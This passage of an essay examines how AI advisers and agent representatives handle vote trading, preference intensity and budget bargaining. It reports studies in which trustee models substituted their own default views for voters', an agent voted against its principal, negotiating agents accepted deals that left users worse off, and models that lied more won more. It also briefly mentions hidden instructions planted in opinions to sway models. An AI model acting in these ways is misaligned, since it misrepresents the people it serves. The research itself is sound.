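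That spring, Democrats switched to a public survey in which members, identified by name, picked a limited number of bills, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Voters could see that the Senate president had given high priority to a bill on noise and lead pollution from small airports. Under the secret system, a bill to buy cameras that detect wildfires had failed year after year without a public vote in the House, and it was hard to find out who had opposed it.

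Publishing the ballots also has a drawback. Hansen valued secrecy because it let members vote for what they really wanted without political pressure. Secrecy also made collusion harder, since two members who agreed to split their credits couldn't check each other's ballots. If Colorado brought quadratic voting back with public ballots, members could enforce such deals, and their ballots might become less accurate.

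### Asking people in surveys

Surveys can collect similar information, and respondents have less reason to exaggerate because the results don't decide anything. The randomized study by Cavaillé and colleagues included a quadratic format, in which respondents used a fixed budget to buy votes for or against policies. Both this format and added questions about personal importance were better than agree-or-disagree items alone at identifying people who act on their opinions. An analyst who can't explain quadratic pricing to respondents can still learn something by asking how important each issue is to them.

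Even coarse reports of how strongly people feel can be useful. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people often find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to give it a number, and that many datasets already record this. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) shows that a voting rule can lose a great deal of efficiency by ignoring such reports, even when reporting is optional. If nobody reports, however, the rule has only rankings to use. In that paper's model, the best rankings-only rule without a lottery can guarantee only that voters' total dissatisfaction is at most three times the lowest possible.

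Turnout is another possible measure, because people who care little are less likely to vote. In theory, ordinary majority voting can then maximize total welfare in a large electorate, unless voting is systematically harder for one side. Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose in *Cloud Voting* that turnout decide who has the final say on an issue. If parliament is only slightly biased, the best rule in their model lets parliament decide when turnout is low and citizens decide when it is high. High turnout may show that an issue matters, but it doesn't show which side cares more.

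### What a negotiated deal can add

Ballots and surveys include people who have nothing to trade, and a committee chair gets no more credits than anyone else. But participants respond to a fixed list of proposals, usually one at a time, while negotiators can attach conditions and change the list.

| | What it shows about intensity | Conditional offers | New proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes | Which issues a person cares about most | No | No |
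| Quadratic voting with money | Willingness to pay | No | No |
| Quadratic voting with credits | Ratios between a person's own issues | No | No |
| Survey questions on importance | Rough priorities | Only if the survey asks | Rarely |
| Negotiated deal | Which of a trader's own issues matters more | Yes | Yes |

Conditions matter when one proposal is worth little without another. Suppose North would gain 10 if the council built both a bridge and the road to it, but would lose 2 if it built only one. With separate ballots, her vote on the bridge depends on whether she expects the road to pass. If she thinks the road has a one-in-seven chance, her expected gain from the bridge equals her expected loss, and she spends no credits on it. An AI policy optimizer that used her ballot would treat her as indifferent to the bridge. In a negotiation, she could offer to support South's pool if the council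 built both the bridge and the road. An organizer could also put the two on the ballot as one item, but someone would first have to know that they belonged together.

New compromises are even harder to capture. When North and South realized that one building could hold both the library and the pool, they found an option that no ballot had listed. Credits spent on the two original projects would not reveal this option, but a human or AI interviewer might find it by asking each district what it would accept instead.

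Colorado's leaders needed this kind of information even after the 2019 vote. They found money for more than 40 bills, partly by cutting the cost of lower-priority ones. The credits helped them decide which bills to protect, but did not show how far they could cut the others before the programs stopped being worth having.

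## What an AI adviser gets wrong when it ignores, copies or replaces bargaining

Whatever evidence an AI policy optimizer uses, it has to turn that evidence into a score for each policy. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set out the arithmetic in a simple form. The optimizer describes each policy x by a list of features φ(x), such as the time a transport plan saves and the taxes it requires. From the choices that person i has made between pairs of options, it estimates how much she values each feature, which gives a list of weights θ<sub>i</sub>. Her predicted gain from a policy is each feature multiplied by its weight, added up:

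u<sub>i</sub>(x) = φ(x) · θ<sub>i</sub>.

The optimizer then recommends the policy with the highest value of

Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>(x),

where w<sub>i</sub> is how much person i counts.

Suppose a plan would save Ann and Bob ten hours a month each and cost each of them $20. Their past choices imply that an hour is worth $3 to Ann and $1 to Bob, so Ann would gain $10 and Bob would lose $10. If both count equally, the total is zero and the plan is no better than doing nothing. If Ann counts for slightly more, the optimizer recommends it. Someone has to choose how much each person counts, and more data on Ann's and Bob's choices won't determine that.

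In the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce introduced in 2020, a program learned to set taxes for simulated workers who gathered materials and built houses. The program tried to maximize equality multiplied by productivity, and it scored 16 percent higher than a standard formula from tax theory. But the researchers had written the workers' preferences themselves, so they didn't have to estimate them.

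### What existing systems estimate

With real citizens, the preferences have to come from data. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, used an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Its 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programs. The researchers trained language models on half the participants' choices, along with details such as their age, education and political views. They then had the models predict the other half's choices. The best model was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

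The models also tended to be more accurate than a rule that assumed people on the left always choose Lula da Silva's proposals and people on the right always choose Jair Bolsonaro's. Gudiño and colleagues hope that such predictions will let citizens "unbundle" the packages that parties offer. However, the models had only a demographic description of each person in the test half, so two people with the same description would get the same prediction. The models were also more accurate for liberals and college graduates. A choice between two proposals shows which one a person prefers, but not what she would give up for it.

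Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, extends the method to lawmakers, using Swiss parliamentary records to build a software agent for each one. Agents from the same party then deliberate to produce statements that cover the party's range of opinion. Such an agent could treat traded votes as the member's own views. If a member voted for a colleague's tunnel to get a railway station, her agent might argue for tunnels.

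Other systems try to judge what would be good for people. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles on 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a language model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored the consequences of a yes and a no vote for that voter from 0 to 100. In one version it gave separate scores for the short and long term, and the researchers combined them as

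U = αu<sub>short</sub> + (1 − α)u<sub>long</sub>.

Suppose a model scores a yes vote on a fuel tax at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no vote at 60 and 50. The trustee votes yes if α, the weight on the short term, is below 0.6, so the person who sets α may decide the vote.

On questions where experts largely agree, such as whether to limit carbon emissions, trustees that emphasized the long term moved toward the experts. Support for limits rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. On contested questions, they moved toward each model's default position, the one it gave when it had no voter to represent. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent, and GPT-4o's agreement with its own defaults rose from 63 to 83 percent. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income voters. The four models Fulay and colleagues tested have since been replaced, but the pattern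 was more evident in the larger ones, so more capable models may still show it.

A trustee's intensity scores are a model's guesses, though they look like measurements, and nobody could check them because the voters were invented. An optimizer that added them up would partly be adding up the model's own opinions.

Those opinions are fairly consistent. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate economic outcomes that differed in several ways at once. Most models put high growth, low unemployment and low inequality ahead of low inflation and low public debt. Many voters would agree, but the ranking came from the models' training, and a retiree living on fixed savings might well put low inflation first.

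AI systems can also draft positions for people to agree on. In the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, one language model writes candidate statements from a group's opinions and another predicts which ones participants will endorse. More than 56 percent of participants preferred its statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the system found common ground better than human mediators did and left groups less divided.

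The system's first drafts weighted opinions in proportion to how many people held them, but after participants wrote critiques, the system gave minorities extra weight. That would make sense if the minorities cared more, but the number of people on each side doesn't measure how much they care. People may also agree on a statement because it leaves out whatever they would have to bargain over. North, South and East could all endorse "better local facilities" and still disagree about the library.

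### Advice that officials already use

Many officials consult general chatbots, usually without giving them any data on citizens' preferences. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes Redbox, a British government tool that had over 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. The government was winding it down by October, as departments moved to commercial products. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often used a chatbot for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used one in his role as minister.

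Governments haven't settled on common rules for civil servants' use of AI. Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media (Hosford 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). In Britain, the AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI (Koopman 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*).

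AlgorithmWatch also tested prompts of the kind an official might write. In one, the user was preparing a text for a prominent German politician and asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Replacing a Social Democrat's name with a Christian Democrat's reversed the answer, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Other prompts didn't have this effect, and the tests were small. But an official who relied on such an answer could mistake the minister's known preferences for evidence about the policy. If many officials wrote similar prompts, they could also mistake the similar answers they received for a consensus.

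### Three advisers and three projects

In the council of North, South and East, each member gains H from their own project and loses 2 from each of the others. Suppose the council asks an AI adviser which projects to build. An adviser that ignores deals and follows the majority on each project recommends building nothing, because every project fails by two votes to one. An adviser that copies the deal between North and South recommends the library and the pool. An adviser given the true intensities recommends the set of projects with the highest total welfare.

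| Adviser | Recommendation | Total if H = 5 | Total if H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores deals | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the deal | Library and pool | +2 | −2 |
| Has the true intensities | All three if H = 5, nothing if H = 3 | +3 | 0 |

Ignoring deals gives the best result when H = 3, but only by luck, because the adviser would also recommend nothing if H were 500. Copying deals does fairly well when H = 5, but it leaves East with a loss of 4 that the council could have avoided by building the clinic too. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that an optimizer can maximize total welfare while limiting how much anyone loses. With a loss limit of 3, the optimizer would have to reject the library and pool deal but could still recommend all three projects.

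No real adviser has the true intensities. Let p be the chance that H is 5, and suppose it is otherwise 3. North and South make the same deal in both cases, so an adviser that copies it can expect a total of

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

Ignoring therefore beats copying whenever p is less than one half. More generally, the deal is worth 2(H − 4), so copying such deals produces a net benefit only if H averages more than 4 among the councils that make them. The adviser can't learn whether that average is above 4 by studying more deals of the same kind, because members trade whenever H is above 2.

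Now suppose an adviser estimates H, recommends all three projects if the estimate is above 4, and otherwise recommends nothing. If it gets this wrong with probability q, the expected total is

3p(1 − q) − 3(1 − p)q = 3(p − q).

The table assumes the errors follow a bell curve. The adviser is wrong 16 percent of the time if their standard deviation is 1, and 31 percent of the time if it is 2.

| Chance that H = 5 | Ignore | Copy | Estimate, small errors | Estimate, large errors |
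|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 80% | 0 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +1.5 |

Ignoring deals is best only when most deals are harmful and the estimates are poor. Even then, an adviser with a good idea of p could do as well by requiring a higher estimate before recommending anything. Copying deals comes last or ties for last in the top two rows. In the bottom row, it would do better than estimating only if the adviser were wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

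Estimates based on ratings can have errors that large. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* considers a scale from 1 for "extremely unliked" to 7 for "extremely liked". The steps between numbers may not be equal, people may understand the words differently, and how much people like an outcome is only part of its value.

People may also mislead the adviser on purpose. Suppose H = 3 and the adviser accepts the members' reports without checking them. If North claims that the library is worth 8 to her, the adviser calculates its net value as 8 − 4 = +4 and recommends it, and North gains 3. South and East have the same incentive. If all three exaggerate, the council builds everything and total welfare falls by 3, which is worse than copying the deal. Gudiño-Rosero studies another risk, which is that someone can hide instructions in a written opinion to make a model amplify one view or suppress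 another.

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, voting issue by issue removes the incentive to exaggerate because it counts only which side each person is on. But that means it discards information the adviser needs about how strongly people care.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train them on human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that scores answers to match those comparisons. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behavior. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when people disagree, an idealized reward model ranks answers as the Borda count would. This voting rule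 scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen rival.

Under the Borda count, the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer a library to a pool. Someone then adds a second pool design that everyone likes slightly less than the first, though the other 40 residents still prefer it to the library. The library wins 60 percent against each pool, for an average of 60 percent. The first pool wins 40 percent against the library and 100 percent against the second pool, for an average of 70 percent, so it now ranks first. An official who chose the options for an optimizer like this would have some of the power of a committee chair.

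Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare such methods can lose. They define a method's distortion as the largest possible value, across all populations, of

(highest achievable average utility) / (average utility the method achieves).

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people could end up with half of what was achievable. The idea comes from voting theory, where rules use only people's rankings, which don't distinguish a strong preference from a near tie. Even when such rules use lotteries, their distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

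Gölz and colleagues get better results by assuming that people make mistakes. In their model, each option is worth between 0 and 1 to a person, and she chooses a over b with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(u(a) − u(b))</sup>).

People sometimes choose the option they like less, mostly when the two are close. The higher β is, the rarer these mistakes are.

How often people make mistakes indicates how strongly they prefer one option. In the first bus-line town, riders would each lose $100 if the line closed and non-riders would each gain $10. If $100 counts as 1 and β = 5, riders choose to keep the line 99 percent of the time, but non-riders choose to close it just over 60 percent of the time because they have so little at stake. Keeping the line wins 62 percent of all comparisons. In the second town, where riders would lose only $5, it wins 45 percent. The comparisons give the right answer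 in both towns, unlike a majority vote.

With β = 50, non-riders would choose correctly 99 percent of the time, and keeping the line would win only 40 percent of comparisons in the first town. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that comparisons contain no information about intensity if people never make mistakes.

Even with mistakes, the method can fail. Suppose 20 of 100 residents value a clinic at 1 and a park at 0, while the other 80 value the park at 0.1 and the clinic at 0. With β = 5, each wins almost exactly half of the comparisons, yet the clinic is worth 0.20 to the average resident and the park only 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use a population like this, with many options like the park, to prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

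(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>).

This limit is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. RLHF does worse, especially when developers restrict how far the model can move from its original behavior.

| Method | Worst-case distortion for large β, no limit on movement | With a limit |
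|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most proportional to β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential result made RLHF look alarming, but in 2026 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that diverse preferences alone don't cause such a large loss. Haghtalab worked on both papers. The loss grows that large when the answers people compare are very different from those the original model tends to give. If some answers appear in the comparisons up to 20 times as often as the model would produce them, the mismatch B is the logarithm of 20, or about 3. In a typical case, distortion is roughly proportional to βB for a version of RLHF that caps extreme reward scores. Without a mismatch, it is at most proportional to β, as it is for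 the best possible method. RLHF can therefore be a reasonable way to serve people who disagree, though some loss remains.

### From chatbots to legislation

These bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't predict how much welfare a real adviser would lose. Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees, with a single simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their own method, which can give different groups different answers. A chatbot can use this method because each user gets a separate answer, but a town has to make one decision for everyone about whether to keep a bus line open.

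Distortion also depends on where the utility scale starts. When H = 5, the adviser that ignores deals achieves total welfare of 0 out of a possible 3, so the ratio is infinite. If each member already gets 10 from the council's other services and the calculation includes that benefit, the ratio is 33/30, or 1.1. The loss is 3 in both cases, so the difference in total welfare is a clearer measure for decisions with winners and losers.

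The model of mistakes fits lawmakers poorly. A member who barely cares about a bill may follow her party or trade her vote instead of voting at random, so what look like mistakes could reflect loyalty or a bargain. The model also assumes the same β for everyone, which implicitly supplies the common unit for comparing how strongly people feel that Arrow found missing. If activists answer more decisively than other people with equally strong feelings, an optimizer will wrongly infer that the activists care more.

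One lesson that does carry over to legislation is that collecting more of the same votes won't necessarily show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues note that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, since both produce a tie. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. Asking people to choose the best of three options, or recording how long they take to answer, can also help. A million one-question polls may therefore give an optimizer less information about intensity than a few thousand longer interviews.

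### Using deals as one input among several

An adviser could also combine the bargaining record with other evidence, after correcting it for power. Take the budget for South's pool, which came to $6 million when the two districts cared equally but South had twice as much power. Let D be how much more South seems to care than North if the adviser assumes equal power, which is 2 here. Let P be South's power relative to North's, and let S be a survey's estimate of how much more South cares. The adviser can estimate the true ratio R from

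log R = k(log D − log P) + (1 − k) log S,

where k is the weight on the deal. If the errors in the three figures are unrelated and have variances v<sub>D</sub>, v<sub>P</sub> and v<sub>S</sub> on the logarithmic scale, the best weight is

k = v<sub>S</sub> / (v<sub>S</sub> + v<sub>D</sub> + v<sub>P</sub>).

An adviser with almost no information about the members' power should therefore rely almost entirely on the survey. In the table below, the survey wrongly suggests that South cares 1.5 times as much, and k is one half wherever the adviser uses the deal.

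| Evidence | Estimated ratio | Budget the adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 1.50 | $5.4 million |
| Survey and deal, no correction for power | 1.73 | $5.7 million |
| Survey and deal, assuming South has 1.5 times the power | 1.41 | $5.3 million |
| Survey and deal, with the correct power | 1.22 | $5.0 million |
| Truth | 1.00 | $4.5 million |

Adding the deal to the survey without correcting for South's power makes the estimate worse. With a correction, even one that underestimates that power, the estimate is better than the one the survey alone gives. But if the survey's estimate had been almost right, at 1.1, the same rough correction would have raised it to about 1.2 and made it worse.

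To make the correction, an analyst needs evidence of legislators' power that comes from outside the deal. For earmarks, the analyst could use published requests and the extra money that states receive when their senators become committee chairs. For ordinary vote trades, the analyst would first have to establish that a trade took place.

The adviser's builders would also need to test whether the bargaining record improves the estimates. They could give residents of some districts a ballot with credits, withhold the results from the optimizer, and check whether it predicts those residents' priorities better with the record than without it. If the error doesn't fall, they should leave the record out. This test would only cover priorities within each district, so the builders would still have to decide openly how to compare districts.

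Lawmakers would soon learn that their deals affected the adviser's recommendations. Two members who both wanted a library and a pool could stage a trade to make each project look like a priority. Older records would be safer because members made those deals before they had a reason to influence the adviser, but the records would become outdated as districts changed. The adviser's builders could also give more weight to deals in which a member accepted something her district had publicly opposed, since such a concession is harder to fake.

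Deals would still not show how much East loses, so the adviser would need to survey the people left out of each bargain. It could then inform lawmakers without deciding for them. *AI preference prediction and policy making* (Lim and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes between these uses of AI predictions and suggests that policymakers use predictions to look for likely objections and check their own beliefs about what the public will accept. Before the council voted on the library and the pool, for example, the adviser could report that East probably loses 4 and that adding the clinic would leave all three districts better off if H is 5. If H might be 3, the adviser could recommend finding out more before anything is built.

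## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

A government could let people keep bargaining through agent representatives, AI agents that each argue, vote or bargain for one person, instead of asking one AI adviser to work out what everyone wants. East's residents could each have one, and so could the million sugar consumers who had too little at stake to organize. The agents' deals would form a new bargaining record, but it would show how strongly people felt only if the agents knew this and little else decided who won.

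### What gave agents influence over a budget

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested such a system at Google DeepMind. Each agent interviews the person it will represent, then joins a group chat with four other agents. Every agent sends one message per round, and after each round another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts or revises a policy.

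The researchers developed the system with personas, fictional people described in detail by a language model. In 1,000 early discussions, the agents wrote rules for groups of AI agents that work together. They agreed so quickly that the Policy Writer ended every discussion at the first opportunity, and for 90 percent of personas, the group's policy included the rule they most wanted. Because a list of rules can include something for everyone, the researchers set a harder task, dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, more money for limiting government surveillance left less for making companies ask permission to use personal data.

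In 5,947 of these budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied six things about each agent: how long its messages were, how cooperative it was, how analytically it argued, whether it asked for specific percentages, when it spoke, and which of five companies' models it ran on. They measured influence by comparing the group's final budget with the one the persona had wanted beforehand. If the persona wanted to give priority k a share of p<sub>k</sub> percent and the group gave it g<sub>k</sub> percent, the score is

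100 − ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> |p<sub>k</sub> − g<sub>k</sub>|.

A persona who wanted shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and whose group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, would score 90.

Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific percentages or spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models and Mistral Large the least. Arguing more analytically made no significant difference. A second experiment, which used 6,000 discussions and only Google's Gemini models, confirmed the pattern and measured the size of each effect.

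| Difference between agents | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 points |
| Stating the persona's preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 points |
| Having an agent in the group at all | 6.2 points |

The first two rows apply the average effect across the whole range the researchers tested. If the effects can be added together, an agent that wrote at length and refused to compromise gained about 6.5 points more than a brief and friendly one. That is slightly more than the average persona gained from having an agent in the group.

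These advantages are noise in the same sense as in lawmakers' deals, because they vary for reasons unrelated to how strongly people feel. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so a persona with a long-winded agent cared no more about privacy than one with a terse agent. An analyst who used the final budget to infer what people felt strongly about would partly be measuring message length.

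Outside an experiment, people who care more might well give their agents longer and firmer instructions, and Anthis and colleagues accept that this could sometimes justify more influence. But asking an agent to write more takes no effort, unlike attending a rally in Hill's model, so everyone will ask for long messages once they know that these bring more influence.

Some personas told their agents to demand more extreme percentages than they really wanted, to pull the budget towards them. This worked less well than stating the true percentages in the main experiment, and about as well in the Gemini one. But as with the Californians' 100 points, every persona had the same 100 percent to divide, so the budgets couldn't show who had the most at stake.

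One advantage the system has over a legislature is that it can keep every message and instruction. An analyst could use these records to estimate how much an agent gains by speaking last and subtract it, which is much harder to do for the influence of a committee chair's phone calls.

### Being represented and taking part

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans to try three ways of writing a budget, each on a different topic. In the first, the person joined a chat with four AI agents playing personas. In the second, an agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the chat. In the third, an AI wrote the budget alone, using its interview with the person and four mock interviews with personas.

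| | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Fairness compared with the single AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 | +0.30 |
| Agent representative | 6.9 | +0.25 |
| Single AI | 6.1 | 0 |

The fairness figures are in standard deviations. The small difference between taking part and having an agent could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues calculate that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. The 68 percent matches the results of a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. When people compared all three processes at the end on the ten-point scale, agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

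People generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part. Some seem to have valued having a say for its own sake. One wrote of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

This bears on legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept a decision as fairly made. It doesn't show that the agents' budgets reflected intensity better than the single AI's did, since people may like a process that measures their priorities badly. A city could ignore the lower ratings if it used agents only to collect information. If it expected residents to accept the result, it would have to consider those ratings and the fact that 80 percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system.

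The comparison also makes agents look slightly better or worse, depending on the alternative, because nobody in the study debated with other humans. When the researchers asked people to imagine doing so, they split evenly between preferring human debate and preferring an agent.

### A legislature of students' agents

The agents at Google DeepMind discussed one budget at a time, so they had no other issue to trade. In a 2026 class at Stanford's business school, agents could buy and sell votes. According to Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an account by the instructors, thirty undergraduates first voted on ten real shareholder proposals. The students then taught their own agents about their views, without knowing that the ten votes would serve as a test. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

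On average, the agents agreed with their students on 62 percent of the votes, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. One of these two students had asked her agent for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his agent to argue with him.

The following week, the class put the agents in a simulated legislature with three of the most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens it could offer other agents for their votes. Software enforced every deal, and students could only watch.

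One agent behaved much as Buchanan and Tullock would have expected. It sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. Nobody had told it to do this, and the instructors warn that it may have been a fluke. Another agent voted against its student on every proposal. A third changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most, for no clear reason.

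Many agents also paid others that were already voting their way. This can protect against a rival's offer, and the students in Casella and Palfrey's laboratory also collected votes they didn't need. But Free Systems found no sign that the agents had worked out whose vote was pivotal. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully. An observer who added up the payments would have learned very little about what the students wanted.

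The instructors concluded that almost none of the agents had learned what their students would fight for, what they would give up, or where they would refuse to compromise. The training had mostly covered which side the students were on. Suppose North's agent has learned only that she wants the library and opposes the pool, and South's agent offers to swap votes. She gains 3 from the swap if she values the library at 5 and the pool at −2, but loses 3 if she values them at 2 and −5. Her agent has the same information in both cases, so it can only guess whether the swap would help her.

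Even the predictions of which side a person would take were uncertain. An agent that is right about one proposal 62 percent of the time would be right about both proposals in a swap only 38 percent of the time, if its errors are unrelated. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to ask people how much each proposal mattered to them.

### Simulated parliaments

Some researchers supply this missing information themselves. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) built a parliament of language models with committees, a bureaucracy and lobbyists, and gave it 100 fictional bills. Each bill had a numerical effect on each district, and members elected by districts received a rough estimate of that effect along with their party's position.

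When the two conflicted, members running on Qwen3-14B sided with their districts 6 percent of the time, while those running on Gemma-4-12B did so 54 percent of the time. Whether a district's needs showed up in the voting record could therefore depend on which model its member ran on. Messages from lobbyists, who were free to mislead members, also had a large effect, even without money. About 90 percent of Qwen members who heard only from an industry that would gain from a bill voted for it, compared with about 30 percent of those who heard only from an industry that would lose.

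Onami and colleagues also removed one influence at a time and counted how many bills' results changed. Removing party discipline changed the result for 29 percent of bills, and removing district interests changed it for 20 percent. Parties may matter more here partly because they were always fully for or against a bill, while its effect on a district could be small. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since removing even the least important part of the system changed 16 percent of results. All four models were small, and a stronger one might follow its district more reliably.

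A simulation of real negotiations better shows whether agents can find workable compromises. In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel trained models on the manifestos of the three parties that formed the Flemish government in 2019. The models negotiated over 22 policy areas, and the largest party's model also acted as the broker. The researchers ran the talks three times and traced each clause of the agreements back to the manifestos.

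| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | Matched the real agreement at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from one party's manifesto | 43.7% | 53% |
| Weakened version of a manifesto promise | 13.7% | 47% |
| Combination of competing promises | 13.7% | 59% |
| Error or invention | 28.9% | 28% |

At least a partial match for 45.8 percent of clauses appeared in the agreement that the parties actually signed, but only 9.9 percent matched it fully. That agreement may have been in the model's original training data, which would make the result less impressive. The model's inventions were often precise, such as a target of spending 1.15 percent of national income on education, which no manifesto contained.

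Van Mulders and colleagues label the combined clauses "logrolling", but combining two promises in one clause isn't the same as trading votes. The talks also show little about how strongly the parties cared about each promise. A manifesto doesn't show which promises a party would give up first, and the researchers told the broker how much voting power each party had. As expected, the largest party had the largest share of the traceable influence, at 40 percent.

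### Can agents find good trades?

Agents do much better when they know exactly what each outcome is worth to them. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to negotiate, includes an example with three books, a hat and two balls. One agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing. The other values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. Each gets 8 out of a possible 10 if the first takes the books, the second takes the hat, and they split the balls. To find this division, they have to discover that they value the items differently.

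By this standard, the best models were already ahead of trained people a year ago. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used exercises from a business school's negotiation course. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of students achieved 87 percent of the highest possible joint gain, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 percent. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80 percent, but 90 percent when the researchers prompted them to track the other side's preferences and plan ahead.

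Most of the remaining losses in two-sided talks come from missed opportunities. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply contracts and found that nine models fell an average of 4.56 percentage points short of the best possible joint profit. Acceptable deals with poor terms accounted for 63 percent of the shortfall, failed talks for 24 percent, and deals in which someone agreed to lose money for 12 percent.

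Negotiations with more than two sides, like those in a legislature, seem to be harder for small models. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over five issues, with four votes needed for a deal. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5 percent of games when it answered without reasoning first, but the rate of deals in which someone accepted less than they would have had with no deal was 67.8 percent. That rate was 14.7 percent with reasoning, and 0.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An analyst who assumed that each agent had accepted the deal because its user gained would have been wrong most of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini when it didn't reason first, and almost never with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

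### Do stronger models win more for their users?

People with better agents than others have more bargaining power. In December 2025, Anthropic let 69 employees trade their belongings through agents, each with $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In parallel versions of the market, the company secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5.

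For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A citizen with a weak agent might therefore never find out that she was getting worse deals.

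The advantage isn't always so large. In a simulated consumer market, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 percent more. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 won 60 percent of the gains when it haggled with students over a price, but it did no better than the students when they negotiated over several issues. Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to win a larger share. A rule that required agents to be honest could put law-abiding citizens at a disadvantage unless somebody enforced it for everyone.

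Telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect in Anthropic's market, but uncooperative agents gained influence over the budgets in Google DeepMind's study. This may be because a buyer who meets a stubborn seller can go elsewhere, while the Policy Writer had to produce a budget that took account of everyone in the chat.

Giving everyone the same model would remove one source of unequal power, but people who are good at explaining what they want would still have an advantage, as the two students with perfect scores did.

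### Would cheap negotiation help the people left out?

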